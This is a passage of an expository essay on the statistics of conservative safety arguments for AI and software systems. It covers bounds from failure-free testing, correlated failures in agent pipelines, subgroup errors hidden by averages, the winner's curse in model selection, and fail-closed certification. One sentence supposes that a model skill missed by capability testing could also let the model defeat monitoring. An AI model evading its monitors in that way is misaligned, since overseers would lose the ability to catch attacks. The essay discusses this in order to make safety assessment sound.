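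However, without tests of the new system, even an endless clean record on the old one guarantees no more confidence in the new system than the developer has that the change did no harm. If the developer is 90% sure of that, it can be only 90% sure that the new system is acceptable. To reach 95% in the driving example, the new version would still need about 69 million clean miles of its own.

For a chatbot, the ordering holds if the only change is a filter that blocks some replies, because the filter cannot add harmful ones. The ordering can fail if the developer relies on the filter and trains the model to refuse less. Retraining the model does not guarantee this ordering. The rate of forbidden content rose by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight of the 27 combinations of category and release that OpenAI studied. A developer relying on that history could be at most about 70% confident that a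 given kind of violation would be no more common in the next model.

These calculations also assume that failures on different miles are independent. Tests of a chatbot violate this assumption if they are a thousand rewordings of one question, since passing one makes passing the rest likely. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that assuming independence can make confidence far too high. When the assessor allows for some doubt about independence, confidence at first rises with more clean tests, then peaks and falls towards zero, because a longer clean record is increasingly likely to reflect repetitive tests rather than an excellent system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that confidence does not collapse if the system might have no faults, as with a simple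 reactor shutdown program. A faultless system explains any number of clean tests as well as repetitive testing does.

### Parts that fail together

Dependence also matters when a system has several parts. Suppose an AI agent works through 20 stages, each of which succeeds on 95% of tasks, and the whole task succeeds only if every stage does. If the stages fail independently, the success rate is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If they all fail on the same 5% of tasks, it is 95%. If each stage fails on a different 5%, every task fails somewhere and the success rate is zero. Without an assumption about dependence, the lower bound is

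sum of the success rates − (number of stages − 1) = 19 − 19 = 0

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* shows that multiplying the success rates of stages in a chain, often described as conservative, is conservative if the stages tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, because the product is then too low. But the product can be too high if one stage tends to fail where another succeeds, for example because careful early work uses up the time for later stages.

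Assuming that failures are independent understates the reliability of a chain, but it overstates the protection from a backup. For example, a developer might have a second model check the first one's work and assume that an error gets through only if both fail. The paper tested two copies of the same small language model on 6,000 retail and financial tasks. One copy failed on 39.4% of tasks and the other on 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%, which is 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. For a chain, which needs both copies to succeed, the same data give a success rate of 59.7%, compared with the 38.1% that independence implies.

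In this experiment the second copy received the first one's output, so an early mistake could also have caused the later one. But the same pattern appeared in other arrangements where the models did not see each other's work. Using a different company's model as the second one reduced the overlap, but both models still failed on 33.1% of tasks, compared with the 14.0% expected if their failures were independent. The tasks were hard for these models, and stronger models that fail less often could show a different degree of overlap.

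The paper's certificate has three tiers that depend on what the developer has measured. The top tier applies if the developer has run the whole system from start to finish, and gives an ordinary lower confidence bound computed from its observed success rate. Otherwise, the next tier uses the success rates of individual stages, pairs of stages and any larger groups measured. Its bound is the lowest success rate that a computer search finds among all joint distributions that fit these measurements, allowing for sampling error. In an example with four stages and 717 tasks, all four stages succeeded on 53.3% of tasks. Data on single stages and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.6%, and adding data on groups of three raised it to 41.2%.

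The third tier fits a standard statistical model of dependence, and the paper treats it only as a diagnostic. In one simulation, the fitted model was wrong even though it matched the success rates of single stages and pairs of stages. Its 95% lower bound was valid in 36% of simulated datasets with 250 tasks and 1% of those with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. The second tier's bound was valid in every dataset.

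The certificate uses the second tier unless the developer states that it ran the whole system, so a developer who forgets to state this gets a bound that is lower than necessary but still valid. The first two tiers still assume that the tasks are independent draws from the same mix. For 20 stages, the second tier's search would cover about a million combinations of successes and failures, and the paper recommends it only for around eight stages or fewer. Running the whole chain is simpler if it can be done safely.

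### Every quantity at its pessimistic end

Evaluators can set an upper bound by giving each uncertain quantity its worst plausible value. Suppose a test finds 10 violations per 100,000 replies. Real users might provoke violations up to twice as often as the test prompts do, the grader might miss up to half of the violations, and the real tools might as much as double the rate. Together, these could multiply the rate by eight, so the upper bound is 80 per 100,000, before accounting for sampling error. The argument holds only if each range contains the true value, moving any quantity towards its pessimistic end always makes the result worse, and the calculation includes everything that matters.

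The second premise can fail when the same numbers are used for another purpose. Suppose a grader with no false alarms flags 10% of replies before safety training and 6% after it. If the grader catches every violation, the training has cut the violation rate by 4 percentage points. If it catches only half, the true rates are 20% and 12%, a cut of 8 points. Assuming that the grader misses violations therefore gives a pessimistic estimate of the violation rate but an optimistic estimate of the training's benefit.

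Zhao and colleagues warn of the same mistake with priors. In their first driving example, the prior that gives the least confidence that the limit is met places the company's 10% doubt just above that limit. After a million clean miles, this prior gives an expected rate of about 1.2 deaths per billion miles. But the company's beliefs also allow the 10% to be placed at a much higher rate, in which case the expected rate could be as high as about 39 per billion. Reusing the first prior to estimate expected deaths could therefore understate them by a factor of more than 30.

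Even when all the premises hold, the bound may be much too high. If the three factors were independent and each was equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, their product would average about 3.4 and would exceed 6 only 2.6% of the time. A developer who always multiplied by eight would often withhold acceptable systems. A smaller combined margin is reasonable only with evidence that the factors do not tend to be high together. They might tend to be high together if, for example, the users who write the most provocative prompts also use the most unusual tools.

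Large margins also don't account for a mechanism that the calculation omits. If the test contained no file attachments, but 1% of real conversations have them and the model breaks the rule in 10% of those, attachments alone add 100 violations per 100,000 conversations, which exceeds the bound of 80. Raising each margin from 2 to 2.2 would raise the bound to 106, but that would be enough only by accident.

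Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple formula for the possibility that a safety argument is wrong. If an assessor is confident to degree c that the failure probability is at most q, and certain that it is at most Q even if the argument is wrong, the chance of failure in the next use is at most

c × q + (1 − c) × Q

With q at one in a billion, c at 99% and Q at one in 1,000, this comes to about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong, so improving the claim to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. In early use, an extra margin helps mainly by making the argument more likely to be right. A margin that only covers errors the assessor had already allowed for does not increase c.

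A second argument that does not depend on the same assumptions can lower the bound on the probability of failure. Suppose that if the first argument is wrong, there is still a 90% chance that a backup keeps the failure probability below one in 100,000. The overall bound then falls from about ten in a million to about 1.1 in a million. For an AI system, the first argument might be that the model cannot carry out an attack, and the backup might be that monitoring would stop one. The backup helps much less if a skill that the capability test missed would also let the model defeat the monitoring. Strigini (2025) uses this reasoning to explain why regulators welcome evidence for a weaker claim even when the main claim seems to make it unnecessary.

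Operation without failures gradually reduces the remaining doubt, provided that people would notice failures. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor who starts out 80% confident that the accident risk per use is at most one in 100,000 needs about 1,000 uses without an accident before they can safely bound the risk of the next use at even one in 10,000. Introducing a system in small numbers limits the harm during that period. Backup arguments matter most then, because they stop helping once the operating record is long enough.

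## When does a correction hide a failure?

A conservative argument usually ends in one number for the whole system, such as a failure rate of at most 4%. That number can be correct while the system fails badly for some users.

Suppose tests show an error rate of 4%, and the developer treats it as an upper bound on the rate in deployment. In use, 95% of users get wrong answers 2% of the time. The other 5%, who write in a language the model knows poorly, get them 30% of the time. If everyone sends equally many requests, the average is

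0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

The bound holds, but the model is wrong almost a third of the time for one user in 20. Even a perfect correction, from 4% to exactly 3.4%, would not reveal this.

An upper bound on the average error rate only weakly limits the error rate for a small group. If a group sends a share w of all requests and the overall error rate is at most 4%, the group's own error rate is at most 4%/w. For a group that sends 5% of requests, that limit is 80%. For any group that sends less than 4%, the model could be wrong on every request.

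The average error also depends on who keeps using the system. In this example, it exceeds 4% once the poorly served group sends more than about 7% of requests. If half of that group stops using the system, the group's share of requests drops to 2.6% and the average error falls to 2.7%, although the model has not changed.

The test data may already contain evidence of the failure. If the group supplied 71 of 1,000 test cases and the error rates were the same as in use, the test would produce about 40 errors, 21 of them in those 71 cases. A breakdown by group would show the problem that the overall error rate of 4% hides.

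### Better overall, worse on most of the images

Averages can also mislead a developer choosing between models. Models with higher average accuracy on the source data tend to have higher average accuracy on the target data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of the target data where this pattern reverses.

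For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the source data and recorded which target examples each model got right. They then searched for the subset of target examples, at a given size, with the lowest correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on the subset. They measured that correlation on models not used in the search. The table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation below −0.3.

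| Dataset | Target examples | Largest subset with a reversed relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (any finding or none) | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 (tumours) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs of objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 (tumours) | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
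| PACS (photographs, sketches and other styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the target images and −0.60 over the subset. A minority of images can outweigh the rest if the models differ more on that minority. Suppose model A gets 70% right on the subset, which is 77% of the images, and 50% right on the remaining images, while model B gets 68% and 80%. B is then ahead overall, by about 71% to 65%, although it is worse on the subset.

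A search over so many examples might find a reversal by chance. Checking the result on new models makes this less likely, and the reversal persisted, though more weakly, when the search and the check used different families of models. The correlation remained positive in random subsets. It was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the search had not merely collected hard or mislabelled cases.

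But the check used new models on the same images, so it does not show that the reversal would recur in new patients. A hospital would also struggle to identify the affected patients. One label for pleural conditions (those of the lining around the lungs) applied to 68% of the chest X-ray subset and 61% of all the target images, too small a difference to sort patients by. Large vision-language models not trained on the task showed no reversal, perhaps because both settings were equally new to them or because their training data already included the public datasets.

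MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. That is possible, but a correlation of −0.3 is weak. Source accuracy then accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the models' accuracy on the subset, so the best average model will often rank somewhere in the middle on that subset.

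A developer who has checked that accuracy carries over on standard benchmarks may still not have tested for this problem. A companion paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argues that these benchmarks leave out the shifts that would make a misleading cue harmful.

### The winner's remaining error

Developers often score several systems and release the one with the best corrected result. Suppose ten systems each break a rule in 5% of replies, and each corrected rate is independently off by one percentage point, up or down with equal probability. The lowest corrected rate will be 4% unless all ten errors go up, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The corrected rates are right on average, but the released system's rate is almost always too low. Testing more replies would not help if the error comes from the correction itself, for instance because the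 grader's specificity differs between systems.

One-sided bounds have the same weakness. If all ten systems are slightly too dangerous and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming independent errors. To be 95% confident in the bound for whichever system it chooses, the developer needs 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold. The simplest way to get this is to compute each bound at 99.5% confidence.

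Statisticians call the overestimate of a selected winner the *winner's curse*. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of it comes from the choice of test questions. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new winner's score on the smaller set exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled this excess down to estimate the excess on the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 systems and 500 tasks, the correction lowered the two leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

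To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The adjustment reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. But it corrects only for chance. The adjusted 78.3% still includes any effect of the contamination and faulty tests that OpenAI found in the same benchmark, and a reader who sees the word "adjusted" might assume those problems had been corrected too.

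The overestimate grows when a developer reuses the same test for many decisions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored best on a small test. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements. The final score was higher than accuracy on unused items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the bias in the measured gain on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not lead to better final results than keeping the version with the best score.

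Someone who knows exactly how accurate every system was in the old setting may still pick the wrong one for the new setting. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) reports that model rankings carried over reasonably well on several molecular tasks, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.77. On two other datasets, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.10, so the old ranking was almost useless there.

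### What a bias bound costs

Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, tested a method that allows for both selection and bias. In their example, a ride-hailing company wants to pay drivers extra to work in certain zones. The payments may draw drivers away from neighbouring zones, so the company sets a *guardrail*, here a limit on the trips lost in the 46 zones with the longest waits. It has 8 to 16 candidate plans, and records of half-hour periods when it offered the payments in randomly chosen zones.

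Most plans would put some zone in a situation that the records do not contain, such as having four of its six neighbours paid. The company therefore estimates the effect by fitting a straight line to similar situations, which introduces a bias if the true response is curved. For each zone, the size of this bias is at most

(K/2) × Σ |w| × (distance)²

K is the greatest curvature the company considers possible. The sum runs over the recorded periods in the fit, w is each period's weight, and the distance is the gap between the share of neighbours paid in that period and the share paid under the plan. The method adds up these limits over the guarded zones and subtracts the total from the estimated effect on trips. It also subtracts an allowance for sampling error that covers all the plans at once. Among the plans that still satisfy the guardrail, it picks the one with the greatest estimated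 gain in trips. If no plan satisfies the guardrail, it *abstains* and changes nothing.

Kim and colleagues took demand from 3.1 million real trips in New York but simulated the effects of the payments, so they knew which plans were unsafe. Each row of the table covers 4,800 simulated runs of the scenario where only the guarded zones lose trips to their neighbours.

| Data and method | Unsafe selections | Abstentions | Average gain in trips per half hour |
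|---|---|---|---|
| Three months, no bias bound | 13 | 36% | 181.5 |
| Three months, with bias bound | 2 | 51% | 87.1 |
| Six months, no bias bound | 26 | 23% | 214.4 |
| Six months, with bias bound | 2 | 26% | 175.5 |

With three months of data, the bias bound prevented 11 unsafe selections but halved the gain and caused about 760 more abstentions, or about 69 for each unsafe selection prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse an unsafe plan is than no plan. Most of the protection came from the sampling allowance. With six months of data, a rule that treated the estimates as correct made 755 unsafe selections, and the sampling allowance alone reduced this to 26.

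Without the bias bound, doubling the data doubled the number of unsafe plans selected, because the sampling allowance shrank while the bias remained. With the bound, that number stayed at two, and the extra data reduced the downside of using the bound.

The bound worked partly by luck. Kim and colleagues estimated K from a separate half of the data, and with six months of data the estimate was too low for about half of the guarded zones. The bias exceeded its bound for 0.3% to 0.4% of the plans, but mostly in the direction that overstated losses. They warn that this "favorable bias direction is not guaranteed". In a simulation where losses accelerated as more neighbours received payments, the bias shifted toward understating losses. An unsafe plan passed in 16 of 600 runs without the bound and in none with it.

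The bound protected much less against a mechanism the method had left out. When the simulated losses followed the routes of actual trips, which connect distant zones, 56% of the selected plans were unsafe even with the bias bound. An optional check for missing effects lowered the share only to 40%.

### Reporting more than the corrected figure

Xu and colleagues recommend publishing adjusted scores alongside the raw rankings. For a violation rate, a useful report would give the flagged rate, the assumed sensitivity and specificity, and the corrected rate. A reader who sees only a corrected rate of zero can't tell that the grader flagged 10% of replies and that the correction treated them all as false positives because it assumed a specificity of 90%. Listing each correction separately also shows when errors cancel, as two apparently did in OpenAI's forecast for hateful content, which helps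 prevent someone from fixing only one and increasing the total error.

Reports should also include results for the worst-served group, but selecting the group with the highest observed error rate tends to overstate its true rate. Suppose a developer divides a test into 20 groups of 50 cases, and the true error rate is 4% in every group. There is a 63% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 10% or more. This overstatement makes a release decision more cautious, but it can also lead engineers to work on a problem that does not exist. Testing that group again on new cases would show whether its error rate is really high. Small groups can also hide a problem, because a group with no errors in 50 cases could still have a true error rate of about 6%.

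Another safeguard is to choose the correction before seeing the results it will affect. Otherwise a developer who tries several defensible values for a grader's specificity can report the one that gives the lowest violation rate. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents whose work people partly review. The developer uses one set of cases to choose a rule for which answers to send to a person, then freezes the rule and tests it on other cases. The system qualifies only if a lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. If it does not, the developer must report that the system is not qualified or that the evidence is insufficient, and any change to the rule requires new test cases.

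Their case study covers 16 agents that audit medical records. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. To qualify at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. The rule sends cases to a person when the agent's stated confidence is low, so the amount of review depends on how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which average accuracy does not measure.

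The result also depends on the reviewers. If the agent handles a share c of cases alone with accuracy a, and reviewers resolve the rest with accuracy h,

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Suppose the agent handles 70% of cases alone and gets 75% of them right. To reach 76% overall, before any allowance for sampling error, the reviewers must be right at least about 78% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues propose reporting this minimum so that a hospital can compare it with its own staff's record. They also note that each qualification covers one system and one target chosen in advance. A buyer who tests 16 agents and takes one that qualifies needs bounds that hold for all 16 together.

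### Withholding the claim

A *fail-closed* protocol makes no claim unless every condition for it is met. Geumyoung Kim (2026), in *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions*, proposes one for models that predict quantities such as traffic or electricity demand. The most accurate model may be a poor choice if its forecasts keep changing and each change of plan costs money. The protocol certifies that such costs make the leaderboard's winner the wrong choice only if the evidence passes these checks:

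- The most accurate model is also the most useful one when changes cost nothing.
- Another model is more useful once changes have a cost.
- The result is not a near tie.
- A confidence interval for the loss from choosing the wrong model lies above zero.
- The result recurs across enough repetitions.

Kim fixed the rules and then applied them to 362 combinations of data, decision rule and cost. In 155 of them, the most accurate model was not the most useful, but the protocol certified none. In 96 of these 155 cases, the most accurate and most useful models already differed when changing plans had no cost, or the data for that comparison were missing. Another two were near ties, 32 had too much statistical uncertainty, and 25 did not recur often enough.

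A protocol that never certified anything would get the same result, so Kim also tried it on a clear case. On hourly traffic data, the most accurate model was also the most useful when changes were free, but it was the wrong choice in all 100 repetitions once changes had a substantial cost. The protocol certified this reversal, and it certified nothing in 400 trials with randomly assigned winners.

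The protocol is so strict that it can miss real problems. When Kim reduced the known cases to 20 or fewer repetitions, the protocol certified none of them, and it began certifying them only at around 30. It also left 59 of the 155 apparent reversals for someone to review. Kim stresses that a lack of certification is not evidence of safety.

By default, this protocol guards against false warnings about a leaderboard, which is not the cautious direction for someone about to deploy the winner. When the two winners differed even without costs, the protocol withholds its claim because costs did not cause the difference, but a buyer who followed the leaderboard would still get the less useful model. A release decision should instead withhold the claim that the system is safe enough by default. The ride-hailing method does this by keeping the existing arrangement whenever no plan passes.
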